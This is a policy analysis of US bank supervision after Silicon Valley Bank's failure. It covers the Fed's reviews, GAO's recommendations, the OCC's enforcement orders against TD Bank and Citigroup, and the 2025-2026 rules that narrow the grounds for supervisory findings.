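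The rules also gave SVB a long time before it had to meet large-bank standards. In 2018 the Fed raised the threshold for its closer supervision of large banks from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed SVB's move to that supervision by at least three years. The hours that examiners spent on SVB fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, even though the bank was growing quickly. Senior Fed officials worried that supervisors would apply large-bank standards too early, so staff did little to prepare SVB for them. Once SVB crossed the threshold, it received more time to comply, and it would not have faced its first Fed stress test until 2024.

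A change in the Fed's approach to supervision made staff more cautious. Staff told the reviewers that from 2018 they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before issuing findings or taking enforcement action. In 2021, staff told SVB to expect a memorandum on information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

This explanation relies heavily on interviews with people who had reason to blame their superiors, and the reviewers found no formal policy that required more evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) also warns that staff wrote the review with hindsight and in less than seven weeks. Michael Barr, who oversaw the review, had been vice chair for supervision since July 2022, so supervisors spent months drafting the memorandum during his tenure. Still, the abandoned memorandum is a specific example of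 supervisors holding back because they expected to be overruled.

Capital rules did not force action either, because SVB kept the highest grade for capital and prompt corrective action applies only when capital is low. SVB did not have to count unrealized losses on the securities it held for possible sale in its regulatory capital. Under the pre-2019 rules, those losses would have reduced that capital by $1.9 billion in December 2022. Those rules would also have required more liquid assets, and SVB would have been about 9 percent short in December and 17 percent in February 2023. The Fed cautioned that SVB might have limited its growth to avoid those requirements.

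Even an earlier memorandum might not have saved SVB. Wells Fargo took more than a year to produce an acceptable plan under its 2013 memorandum. By August 2022, SVB's securities had lost value, so selling them to reduce the risk would have meant recording losses. Supervisors probably needed to restrain the bank's growth or its investments in 2021. Instead, in June 2021 the Fed approved the group's merger with Boston Private, which had $10.5 billion in assets. Supervisors still rated SVB satisfactory at the time, and that outdated rating may have made the merger easier to approve.

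### Slow enforcement or misplaced attention

Critics usually say that supervisors saw enough to act but were too slow to force changes. That was one of the main conclusions of the Fed's 2023 review. The Fed's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its internal watchdog, similarly noted in *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) that supervisors had identified weaknesses but did not downgrade the bank until August 2022.

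Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argues that supervisors paid too little attention to financial risk. In a July 2026 speech, *Modernizing financial regulation*, she cited the dozens of open findings at SVB and concluded that "more findings do not equal better supervision." The advisory firm Starling quotes her as saying that the old approach led both examiners and SVB to "overlook or downplay" severe interest rate and liquidity risks. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness at a May 2023 hearing had similarly argued for concentrating on the material risks that could make a bank fail.

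The subjects of the 31 open findings partly support Bowman's argument:

| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Technology, data and outside vendors | 15 |
| Liquidity | 6 |
| Lending and credit losses | 3 |
| Board, risk management program and internal audit | 3 |
| Money laundering and sanctions controls | 2 |
| Interest rate risk | 1 |
| Trust services | 1 |

Only seven of the findings directly concerned liquidity or interest rates, the two financial risks behind the failure. Supervisors did not consider interest rate risk material at SVB until late 2022, so they had not examined it thoroughly. The memorandum's wide scope probably also delayed it, since a short document on liquidity alone would have needed less evidence and negotiation.

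But supervisors had issued the six liquidity findings in November 2021, 16 months before the run. The findings covered the emergency funding plan, the stress tests and the way SVB grouped its deposits, all of which mattered in March 2023. SVB did not test its ability to borrow from the Fed's emergency lending facility in 2022 and lacked the arrangements to pledge collateral quickly. Supervisors had found an important financial risk but failed to make the bank fix it. Spending less time on technology would have freed up examiners, but they would still have needed their colleagues' agreement to escalate.

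Governance and financial risk are also hard to separate in this case, because the managers who changed the bank's assumptions to hide interest rate risk were the ones its board had failed to hold accountable. Supervisors' misplaced attention best explains the late finding on interest rates. Their reluctance to use force better explains what happened with liquidity. A different legal test would not have removed either problem, although the OCC and the FDIC maintain that their narrower 2026 definition of an unsafe or unsound practice would have applied to SVB.

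### The Fed's second review

Bowman called for an independent review in June 2023. The Fed commissioned one in March 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 2026) and hired Starling to lead it. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the earlier internal review as rushed and limited in scope, and says the new one is "not about assigning blame."

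Some policy analysts doubted Starling's independence, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Stephen Scott, the firm's founder, replied that it was interested in "facts, not politics." Several of SVB's independent directors spoke to him, but several former Fed employees refused. That could bias the review toward the bank's account, at least where written records don't settle what happened.

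The new review also drew criticism in the Senate. In a June letter to Bowman (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), a senator cited the 2023 review as evidence that an earlier push to change the Fed's supervisory culture had affected its staff. A July letter to the Fed's inspector general (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) suggested that the new review might be a waste of public money. The government had already reviewed the failure at least three times, and Starling had reportedly asked for two extensions and better contract terms.

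Bowman announced the review's initial findings on September 18, 2026, in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. The review concluded that Fed staff knew, or should have known, about SVB's main vulnerabilities, according to the Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). Risk.net's *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026) says this was the case a year before the collapse. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) reports that Bowman said in October that supervisors had known of the risks at least nine months before the bank failed. Nine months before the failure was June 2022, just after examiners had issued the three MRIAs on governance.

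These findings fit the criticism that supervisors were slow to enforce better than the criticism that they focused on the wrong things. If supervisors knew about the risks, the number of other findings cannot have been the whole problem. "Should have known" is more consistent with Bowman's argument, because it could include risks that examiners overlooked.

Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*, reported that the review found deep cultural failures in the Fed's oversight of banks. Bowman said the findings supported new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). By November she was calling for faster action on risks (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed's Bowman calls for faster action on bank supervision risks*). In testimony published on November 30, she cited the review when explaining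 how the Fed was restructuring its oversight (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*). Bowman and her critics now agree that the Fed acted too late, but they disagree about whether examiners need more freedom to act or a shorter list of things to examine.

### What the Government Accountability Office recommended

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wanted supervisors to have less room for delay. Its first report, *Bank Supervision* (March 2024), covered SVB and Signature Bank, a New York bank under FDIC supervision that failed two days after SVB. According to GAO, the FDIC estimated that SVB's failure would cost its insurance fund $20 billion and Signature's $2.5 billion.

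Supervisors had generally explained their concerns to Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank properly, but they were weaker at escalating them. The Fed's procedures often gave examiners no measurable criteria for recommending an enforcement action. In August 2023, the FDIC changed its procedures so that examiners must consider escalating any concern that is repeated or still uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. The new requirement would have applied to Signature as early as 2019, but examiners could still have considered escalation and decided against it. FDIC officials told GAO that they planned to make escalation the expected response.

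GAO also asked Congress to consider automatic triggers based on factors other than capital, such as interest rate risk, concentrated assets or poor management. SVB could easily have avoided a trigger based on its own models, since management changed its assumptions when the results were bad. Growth would have been harder to disguise, as SVB's assets grew by 198 percent between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33 percent at 19 similar banks. However, a growth trigger would also catch some well-run banks, so supervisors would need a way to release them.

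For its second report, *Bank Supervision* (November 2024), GAO examined documents from 60 institutions and interviewed 109 federal examiners. The institutions were not a representative sample, so the results do not show how common the problems were. GAO found that the OCC generally followed its escalation procedures, which include recording disagreements between examiners and their superiors. At the FDIC, examiners for two banks complained that managers had altered their conclusions without consulting them or had not been open to other views.

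The two reports made these recommendations:

| Addressed to | Recommendation | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Consider triggers other than capital that require early, forceful action | Open; no action by February 2026 |
| Fed | Make escalation procedures clearer, with measurable criteria | Open; the Fed was still evaluating them in August 2026 |
| Fed | Decide whether to issue enforceable standards on governance and risk management | Open; the Fed was assessing options in May 2025 |
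| Fed | Finish the early-remediation rule required by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 | Open; the Fed was still considering it in March 2026 |
| FDIC | Track supervisory recommendations centrally | Implemented |
| FDIC | Make managers consult examiners before changing important findings | Implemented |
| FDIC | Consider rotating the managers responsible for large banks | Open; the FDIC disagrees |

The Fed has not completed any of GAO's three recommendations. One concerns governance standards, which the OCC can enforce through its safety and soundness orders. GAO concluded that the Fed's lack of such standards may have delayed stronger action against SVB. In response to the recommendation on early remediation, the Fed said its other rules already did most of what the law intended.

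### Repairs that waited months for validation

Supervisors can also be slow to close a finding after a bank has fixed the problem. In *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (July 2026), the Federal Reserve OIG examined 15 findings at 13 large institutions supervised from Chicago, Cleveland and New York. Six came from horizontal reviews, in which examiners compare the same practices at several banks. After the bank submitted evidence of its repairs, supervisors took several months to close five of those six findings and about six weeks to close the other.

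The main cause was that staff waited until the next annual horizontal review to finish checking the repairs. Closing a finding also required agreement among the supervisors assigned to the bank, the leaders of the horizontal review and a separate oversight group. The Fed set no deadline for any of these steps. Its computer system was so limited that when a senior officer asked how long validation was taking, staff had to collect the figures by hand.

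The OIG chose the 15 findings by judgment rather than at random, so the delays may not be typical. Six of the nine findings from examinations of individual banks were still open, and the three closed ones showed no pattern of delay. But Board and Reserve Bank staff told the OIG that validation of horizontal findings was often late. Late validation frustrates a bank that has fixed the problem, and it is more dangerous when the fix is inadequate, because nobody discovers that the problem remains.

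The OIG made no recommendations because the Fed had already changed its approach in October 2025. Supervisors now generally rely on a bank's internal auditors to validate repairs, and do their own testing only if they have rated the audit function unsatisfactory. This should reduce the delays, but it depends on up-to-date ratings. A Fed official told the OIG that supervisors review internal audit roughly once every three years, and the OIG advised the Fed to consider doing so more often. SVB tripled in size in two years, and examiners issued their finding on its internal audit only in May 2022, less than ten months before it failed.

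## TD Bank and Citigroup: a second asset cap and an order without one

In January 2023, Michael Hsu, the acting head of the OCC, said the agency would "actively consider imposing growth restrictions" when a bank did not fix known deficiencies on time, according to American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*. Citigroup seemed to fit that description by July 2024. It had been under public orders to repair its risk controls since 2020, and it was far enough behind that the OCC fined it again, but the OCC did not cap its assets. Three months later, the OCC capped the assets of TD's US banks, just after the Canadian group pleaded guilty to money laundering charges.

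### The case against TD

TD Bank Group is Canada's second-largest bank. Its US retail business consists of two national banks, TD Bank and the smaller TD Bank USA, both supervised by the OCC. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, US banks must run a program for detecting money laundering, report large cash transactions and alert the government to suspicious activity.

On October 10, 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to break the first two of these duties and to launder money. Its US parent company pleaded guilty to related charges. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, the bank failed to update its program for known risks from January 2014 to October 2023. Senior executives instead kept budgets level under a policy called the "flat cost paradigm". Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024) reports that the bank deliberately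 left about $18.3 trillion of transactions without automatic monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024.

Most of those transactions were presumably legitimate, but criminals exploited the gap. Prosecutors said a Chinese drug trafficking group bribed bank employees and laundered more than $470 million in cash from fentanyl and other drugs, according to ICIJ's *TD Bank hit with $3B penalty in U.S. money laundering settlement*. Another scheme sent tens of millions of dollars to Colombia.

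News reports usually put TD Bank's penalties at about $3 billion. The Justice Department's share was over $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) announced a $1.3 billion settlement and four years of independent monitoring, Westfair Online reported, and the OCC (2024) imposed a $450 million penalty. These amounts add up to about $3.55 billion, and Banking Dive also added the OCC's penalty to the other two. But ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024) puts the total for all the agencies, including the Federal Reserve, at $3.1 billion. This figure is probably lower because the agencies gave credit for payments to one another.

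The Justice Department based its penalty on a rarely used provision that allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day a bank lacks a working program. It had never before sought the maximum, according to *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea*. In principle, a daily fine gives a bank a strong reason to hurry, but this one could not, because prosecutors added up the days only after almost ten years.

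### A cap with a schedule for shrinking

Section 8 required the OCC to issue an order over these failures, but the agency chose to add the cap. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) justifies the cap much as the Fed justified Wells Fargo's, on the ground that the bank had pursued growth without adequate controls.

The combined assets of TD's two U.S. national banks may not exceed their level on September 30, 2024, which TD Bank Group (2024) put at $434 billion. The limit does not apply to the group's Canadian and other foreign businesses or to its investment bank, TD Securities. The OCC supervises only the national banks, so the group as a whole can keep growing.

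The first test of TD's assets fell on March 31, 2025. As in the Wells Fargo order, the test compares the average of two successive quarters with a fixed limit. But the Fed used Wells Fargo's average assets during each quarter, while the OCC uses TD's balance sheet total on the quarter's last day. TD could therefore exceed the limit for weeks and still comply by shrinking just before the quarter ends.

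The OCC also made TD's cap harder to get lifted than Wells Fargo's. Wells Fargo could grow again before the review of whether its repairs would last, but TD's cap stays until the OCC ends the entire order. Before ending it, the OCC must validate every repair and see it work long enough to show that it will last. A deputy comptroller, a senior OCC official, can temporarily suspend the cap in "unusual circumstances" but cannot use this provision to relax it as a reward for partial progress.

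The clause on further cuts is the main innovation. The Fed had warned Wells Fargo of unspecified "additional restrictions", whereas the OCC told TD what the next sanction could be, how large and how often:

1. TD submits an action plan with a deadline for completing the repairs, and the OCC accepts it.
2. If TD misses that deadline, the deputy comptroller can order it to cut its assets by up to 7 percent of the total reported for the most recent quarter.
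3. TD has 30 days to propose how it will shrink, and 60 days to do so after the OCC accepts the proposal.
4. For each further year of noncompliance, the deputy comptroller can order another cut of up to 7 percent, again measured from the latest quarter.

Suppose the banks are exactly at the cap when they miss the deadline, and the OCC orders the largest possible cut three years in a row. The figures are rounded and in billions of dollars.

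| Cut | Assets before | Largest cut (7%) | Assets after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 434.0 | 30.4 | 403.6 |
| Second year | 403.6 | 28.3 | 375.4 |
| Third year | 375.4 | 26.3 | 349.1 |

Over three years the banks would shrink by about $85 billion in assets, assuming they do not grow between cuts. That is slightly less than 20 percent, rather than 21, because each cut applies to a smaller total. The clause does not make the lower total a new cap, although the OCC could insist on that when it reviews the bank's proposal for shrinking.

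Because the cuts are measured from the latest quarter, TD would get no credit for having already shrunk on its own. If it had shrunk to $390 billion, three full cuts would take it to about $314 billion. A bank that expected to miss its deadline would therefore have some reason to stay close to the cap.

The OCC has much more freedom in tightening the cap than it has under prompt corrective action. Its fact sheet on the case describes prolonged noncompliance as "triggering further potential reductions" (OCC, 2024), but the deputy comptroller can order a smaller cut or none, and the OCC can accept a revised plan with a later deadline. Neither the order nor the fact sheet gives the current deadline, so outsiders cannot tell when the first cut could come.

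Still, a 7 percent cut is a more believable threat than the loss of deposit insurance. A healthy bank can usually sell $30 billion of securities and loans without endangering its depositors, though it might have to accept poor prices to meet a 60-day deadline.

The order also restricts TD in ways unrelated to its total size. TD needs the OCC's consent to open a branch, enter a new market or, once it has improved its procedures, introduce a product with a medium or high risk of money laundering. Before each dividend or share repurchase, the directors must certify that they have given the required fixes enough money and staff. The bank may not rehire anyone who took part in the misconduct. The OCC can also require TD to add related MRAs to its action plan, which makes them enforceable in court through the order.

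### TD under the cap

On the day of the settlement, TD said it would adjust its US balance sheet so that it could keep serving its customers. A capped bank can make room for new loans by selling assets or letting old loans be repaid.

TD has earned more in the United States despite the cap. Place (2026), in *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches*, reported rapidly growing quarterly profits there in August 2026, when the group planned to open 100 US branches by the end of 2028. New branches bring in deposits, which add to a bank's assets unless it gives up other funding. TD therefore either expects the cap to end fairly soon or intends to replace some of its existing business. It also needs regulators' approval for the branches.

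In December 2026 the chief executive, Raymond Chun, called the US repairs TD's top priority and expected management to complete its part of the work in 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). The bank was focusing more on validating the changes and making them last. It spent $561 million on the repairs in 2026 and expected to spend $350 million to $400 million in 2027. Lower spending may mean the most expensive work is over, but it does not show that the program works.

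The cap appears to remain in force, because it lasts as long as the order does and TD has not finished the repairs. Even if management meets its target, the OCC will need time to confirm the results.

### Citigroup's orders of 2020

In 2020, Citigroup's supervisors objected that the bank, one of the world's largest, could not reliably measure its own risks. They did not accuse it of bribery or handling drug money. On October 7 the Fed issued an order against the holding company, Citigroup Inc., and the OCC issued an order and a $400 million penalty against its main bank, Citibank. Citigroup's *Form 8-K* (2020) reproduces all three documents.

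The OCC found that for several years Citibank had lacked adequate risk management, internal controls and data. Its staff produced inaccurate or late reports for managers and regulators, and its pay policies did not encourage good risk management. These weaknesses contributed to violations of laws on fair housing, flood insurance and the sale of foreclosed property, for which the OCC had already fined the bank. Banking Dive traces the order partly to a manually processed payment of $900 million that Citi accidentally sent to creditors of the cosmetics company Revlon.

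The Fed noted that Citigroup had still not adequately corrected deficiencies covered by two earlier public orders, one from 2013 on money laundering controls and one from 2015 on foreign exchange trading. The Federal Reserve (2020) said the company had failed to act promptly and effectively to correct practices the Fed had already identified. Escalation at Citigroup stalled after supervisors had issued public orders, rather than before as at Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank, and supervisors responded by issuing more of them.

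Under the new orders, Citigroup had 120 days to compare its controls over capital, liquidity and legal compliance with Fed requirements. Once the Fed accepted that analysis, Citigroup had 60 days to propose repairs. It also had to describe the intended "end state" for its data and set target dates along the way. The OCC told Citibank to redesign its systems, reduce manual entry and remove duplicate applications. As with TD, the OCC could add related MRAs to the bank's plan.

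The Fed also told Citigroup to put its compliance department under the general counsel, which it had not required of Wells Fargo in 2018. Other banks were moving compliance under their risk departments or the chief executive, according to Simpson Thacher's *Key takeaways from bank regulatory enforcement actions against Citi* (2020). The Fed may have been responding to a particular weakness at Citigroup, but the two orders give other banks little idea of which structure it prefers.

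The OCC restricted only Citibank's growth by acquisition. The bank needed the OCC's consent for significant acquisitions of businesses or asset portfolios, but not for ordinary transactions at about their usual level. It could still take deposits and make loans with no limit on its total size. An analyst at Capital Alpha thought the sanctions were fairly tough but said they could have been much worse, according to Today's General Counsel's *Enforcement Against Citigroup Tough But “Could Have Been Worse”* (2020).

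The OCC reserved the right, if Citibank did not make enough progress, to place further limits on the bank's business, including its dividends, and to require changes among its executives and directors. It set no deadline or schedule for doing so.

### The fines and amendment of July 2024

Almost four years later, the OCC and the Fed concluded that Citigroup had made too little progress on data quality and risk controls. They fined it a combined total of almost $136 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citigroup Sheds a Regulatory Penalty on Risk and Compliance* (2025). That was about a third of the 2020 penalty for the original deficiencies.

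On July 10 the OCC also amended its 2020 order. The amendment required Citibank to set out the money, people and technology it was devoting to the repairs and to identify where it was missing milestones. These requirements addressed a plausible cause of delay but were much milder than the sanctions the OCC had threatened. The agency did not publicly limit dividends, replace executives or cap assets.

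The OCC ended the amendment in December 2025. *Order Terminating the Amendment to the Consent Order* (2025) states that Citibank's safety, soundness and compliance no longer required the amendment. The OCC did not find that Citibank had met the requirements of the amendment or of the 2020 order. It can end an enforcement action when a bank has complied fully, when the unmet requirements have become outdated or irrelevant, or when it moves unmet requirements into a new action (OCC, 2025). It did not specify which of these applied to Citibank.

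American Banker's *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action* took the decision as a sign that regulators were satisfied with some of the work. Citigroup's *Citi Statement on OCC Removal of Amendment to Consent Order* (2025) said that most of the company's programs were "at or nearly at target-state". Its chief financial officer, Mark Mason, still expected to spend 2026 improving data quality, one of the main subjects of the 2020 orders. The progress may have been real, but the OCC released no evidence that outsiders could use to judge it.

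The original orders remained in force after the amendment. In October 2026, Citigroup was preparing an internal audit that it hoped would persuade regulators to lift them, according to unnamed Reuters sources cited in PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026). The bank aimed to submit the audit by the first quarter of 2027. Under the 2020 order, the OCC must still verify the work itself.

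In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren warned Citigroup against a major acquisition, citing its size and past compliance troubles, according to Law360's *Citi Should Be Shrinking, Not Shopping, Sen. Warren Says*. While the OCC's order lasts, the agency can stop Citibank from making a significant acquisition by withholding consent.

### Why TD received the cap

| | TD | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of misconduct | Guilty plea, large-scale laundering and bribed employees | Supervisors' findings of weak controls, with some violations of law |
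| What the OCC restricted | Total assets of the US banks, new branches, markets and riskier products | Significant acquisitions by Citibank |
| Further tightening | Up to 7 percent of assets a year, if the OCC chooses | Unspecified limits, if the OCC chooses |
| Pace of repairs | Management expects to finish its part in 2027, about three years after the order | Internal audit due by early 2027, more than six years after the orders |

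In deciding whether to limit a bank's growth, the OCC seems to have given more weight to the seriousness of the misconduct than to slow repairs, the trigger Hsu's speech had suggested. Its 2024 order capped TD from the start, before the bank could miss a deadline under it, while Citigroup fell behind for years without being capped. TD's case also fits Hsu's policy, because the bank had repeatedly failed to act on suspicious transactions. But its guilty plea made a severe sanction much easier to defend than one based on the risk that poor data might someday endanger a bank.

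TD's repairs seem to be moving faster than Citigroup's, but this is weak evidence that its cap worked. The three-year timeline for TD is management's forecast, and similar forecasts by Wells Fargo's executives proved far too optimistic. TD is rebuilding one program in its US business, while Citigroup has to change data systems and controls throughout a global company. TD also has an independent monitor and a criminal conviction, either of which could have sped up the work without a cap.

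The OCC capped the bank where the misconduct was worst and public pressure was probably strongest, and those conditions would push any management to act, with or without a cap. The two cases also can't show whether Citigroup would have repaired its data sooner under a cap. They provide even less evidence about the 7 percent clause, because if TD's accepted plan runs through 2027, as Chun's forecast suggests, the OCC has not yet had a chance to use the clause.

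## The 2025 and 2026 rules that narrow the grounds for sanctions

The Fed and the OCC sanctioned Wells Fargo and Citigroup under standards that let examiners act on weak governance before it had cost a bank much money. Federal supervisors have since limited their own discretion to do that. In October 2025, the Fed told its examiners to concentrate on threats to a bank's finances. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint rule with the same aim, effective November 2. The rule covers only future supervision and enforcement, and only the banks those two agencies supervise, so it does not bind the Fed.

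### The joint rule

For the OCC and the FDIC, an "unsafe or unsound practice" under section 8 now means a practice, act or failure to act that meets two conditions:

1. It is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation.
2. It has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if it continues, is likely either to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

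A prudent loan that loses money does not meet the first condition, and careless record-keeping may not meet the second. Under the older Horne standard, abnormal harm only had to be a possible consequence.

The OCC and FDIC define financial harm as losses or other damage to a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. These are all the parts of the CAMELS rating except management, so bad management now counts only through its effect on the other five. Damage to a bank's reputation does not count unless it affects the bank's finances. Weak technology sometimes counts, and the agencies give the example of a bank that runs outdated operating systems or neglects security updates, since attackers often use such gaps to shut down services or steal data.

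The agencies declined to put a number on "likely". The harm must be more than speculative or merely possible, but it need not be more likely than not. They also set no period over which to judge the likelihood, and the choice of period can determine whether a harm counts as likely. Suppose a weakness has a 5 percent chance of causing serious harm in any given year. If the years are independent, the chance is 40 percent over ten years and 64 percent over 20. Examiners will have to choose the period case by case, partly according to how large the harm could be.

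The standard for an MRA is lower. Examiners can issue one for an imprudent practice if material financial harm "could reasonably be expected" under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. Those conditions don't have to be the most likely ones, so an examiner can object to a bank that would suffer badly from a plausible rise in interest rates.

Examiners can also issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law, whether or not it harms the bank's finances. The agencies intend to do this only for "substantive" violations, which fall into four groups:

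- repeated violations, or violations that are widespread in a bank or one of its business lines;
- violations with more than a minimal effect on the bank's finances, the accuracy of its records or its customers;
- violations that require more than minimal repayments to the people affected;
- violations that involve misconduct or self-dealing by insiders.

The agencies can make a bank correct a lesser violation but cannot demand anything more unless another law requires it. The FDIC can still issue an MRA later if the bank ignores the instruction. On September 1 the OCC proposed writing the distinction between substantive and technical violations into its regulations, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *Regulators Raise the Bar* (2026).

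This ground has two important gaps. A bank that merely falls short of the agencies' safety and soundness guidelines has not violated a law for this purpose, although the OCC has a separate process for enforcing those guidelines through plans and public orders. The agencies also will not issue MRAs over federal consumer finance laws at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, because Congress gave that supervision to the CFPB. The rule does not change formal enforcement actions for violations of law.

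### Large banks, small banks and individuals

The agencies must adjust both standards to the risk that a bank's size, complexity, activities and capital structure create. As that risk rises, smaller harms count as material, and examiners can look at a single business line instead of the whole bank. The same percentage fall in capital might therefore justify an MRA at one of the largest banks but not at a community bank. Even at a large bank, examiners should not judge harm by its effect on a narrow product that hardly matters to the bank overall.

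Some commenters found it strange to tolerate relatively more risk at small banks, which have fewer resources to absorb a loss. The agencies kept the approach. They also rejected requests for fixed size categories or a published table of expectations, because they thought these would restrict examiners' judgment.

The new definition does not apply to directors, officers, employees and other people connected with a bank. The agencies had proposed to include them, then recognized that one person can rarely do material harm to a very large institution. Under the proposal, a loan officer who failed to secure collateral at a large bank might have escaped any sanction and repeated the misconduct at a small one. The agencies will instead judge individuals by the earlier standards and the relevant court decisions. So the OCC could still bring cases like those against Wells Fargo's former executives.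 But an executive's conduct may now count as an unsafe or unsound practice when the same conduct by the bank does not.

The OCC expects the rule to reduce the number of MRAs and enforcement actions and to save banks more than $100 million a year. The agency acknowledges that the narrower MRA standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, but considers such delays unlikely. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, reads the rule as giving banks more responsibility for managing their own downside risk.

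### The Fed's operating principles

The Fed made its change through a memo to staff. In *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Aiken and Williams (2025) set out the priorities of Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, on October 29. Guynn and Williams replaced that memo with a more detailed one on April 21, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) that the April version favors banks on balance. The Guynn and Williams memo was last updated on September 24, 2026, and some of the April wording may have changed.

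The April memo set two standards for cases that rest on a threat to a bank's safety, as opposed to a violation of law. They differ from the joint rule in wording and perhaps in strictness:

| Measure | How probable the harm must be | How serious it must be |
|---|---|---|
| OCC or FDIC: MRA | It "could reasonably be expected" | Material |
| OCC or FDIC: enforcement action | It is "likely" | Material |
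| Fed: MRA or MRIA | Significant probability | Significant |
| Fed: enforcement action | Abnormal probability | Abnormal |

In the memo, "abnormal" means substantially higher than normal, or significant. The word also appears in the Horne standard, but only to describe the harm. Fed staff must show that the probability of harm is abnormal too. Harm that has already happened can satisfy either of the Fed's standards if it is serious enough.

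Fed staff must estimate the probability and severity in good faith, with enough evidence to make the estimate plausible. A loss would clearly be significant if it left the bank less than well capitalized or drained a large amount of cash or other liquid assets in a short time. For this purpose, staff can measure capital at fair value, which would count unrealized losses like those SVB left out of its regulatory capital.

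The vice chair for supervision can make exceptions to both standards as far as the law permits, so Bowman or a successor could approve a measure that examiners could not take on their own. A future vice chair could also relax or tighten the standards much more easily than the OCC and the FDIC could amend their rule.

Under the memo, staff should also normally record an observation instead of an MRA if a bank identifies its own deficiency and promptly starts a reasonable repair. Once a bank has fully corrected a deficiency, staff should now close the finding, or end the corresponding requirement in an order, without testing whether the repair lasts. If the repair fails later, they can issue a new finding or take stronger action.

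The orders against Wells Fargo and TD, by contrast, required evidence that the repairs would last. Ending an order early spares a bank months of waiting after it has fixed a problem, but if the repair later fails, the Fed may have to negotiate a new order or prove the case for one.

The Fed also made a low rating less likely to lead to a sanction. Before January 16, 2026, it presumed that a large company rated "Deficient-1" on any component would face an informal or formal action. According to the Federal Reserve, such a company may face one under the revised system, depending on the facts. Even with the presumption, supervisors did not finish SVB's memorandum of understanding before the bank failed. The change gives staff still more discretion, although GAO had recommended clearer criteria for escalation.

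The governors approved the new ratings by five votes to one, with Michael Barr dissenting (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). About 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, far more than in 2024. Because the Fed changed the definition of "well managed", part of that increase does not reflect any change in how the banks are run. The federal agencies and state supervisors have also proposed replacing subjective assessments of management in CAMELS ratings with measurable factors.

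The Fed exempted its consumer affairs supervision from the operating principles in a November 2025 letter, summarized in RegAlert's *CA 25-1* (2025).

### The 2026 review of open findings

The Fed also applied its new standards to old findings. In February 2026 it began reviewing every open MRA and MRIA on safety and soundness. By the end of March, examiners had closed some findings that banks had already fixed. They had also closed others that did not meet the new standards, or downgraded them to observations. In a second phase, due to finish by the middle of the year, they worked through the remaining findings with the banks and other agencies.

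The OCC started a similar review. Its head, Jonathan Gould, told bank chief executives in a February 27 letter that the agency would examine open MRAs that had not yet led to enforcement actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026).

The Federal Reserve published counts of open MRAs and MRIAs as of the end of 2025, just before its review began. The averages below are those counts divided by the number of institutions in each group.

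| Group | Institutions | Open findings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| US community banking groups (under $10 billion in assets) | 3,316 | 1,007 | 0.3 |
| US regional groups ($10 billion to $100 billion) | 98 | 154 | 1.6 |
| Other large US groups ($100 billion or more) | 16 | 162 | 10.1 |
| Large foreign banks ($100 billion or more in US assets) | 17 | 174 | 10.2 |
| The eight largest and most interconnected US groups | 8 | 121 | 15.1 |

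The community groups had 62 percent of these 1,618 findings, although most of these groups probably had none. They had about 325 findings per trillion dollars of assets, compared with about 7 at the eight largest groups. This does not prove that examiners were too hard on small banks, since even the smallest bank needs its own basic controls.

At community and regional groups, the largest category of findings was technology and operational risk, followed by risk management and internal controls. Many findings in these categories concern failures that have not yet caused a loss, so the new standards are likely to affect these categories most. The number of findings at these banks had already fallen during 2025 to roughly its level before the 2023 bank failures.

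### The case for narrower grounds

Supporters of the changes argue that examiners spent too much time on trivial matters. Bowman (2026) told the House Financial Services Committee in June that many of the findings in the Fed's review cited faulty procedures or documents rather than threats to safety. She said other findings held smaller banks to the best practices of the largest ones. In her view, such findings distracted examiners and managers from serious risks and discouraged innovation.

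Bowman did not tell the committee how many findings fell into each group. Fed staff also sorted the findings by the standard she wanted to introduce, so the review could hardly have shown that the standard was too narrow. But only one of the open findings at SVB concerned interest rate risk, which offers some support for her argument.

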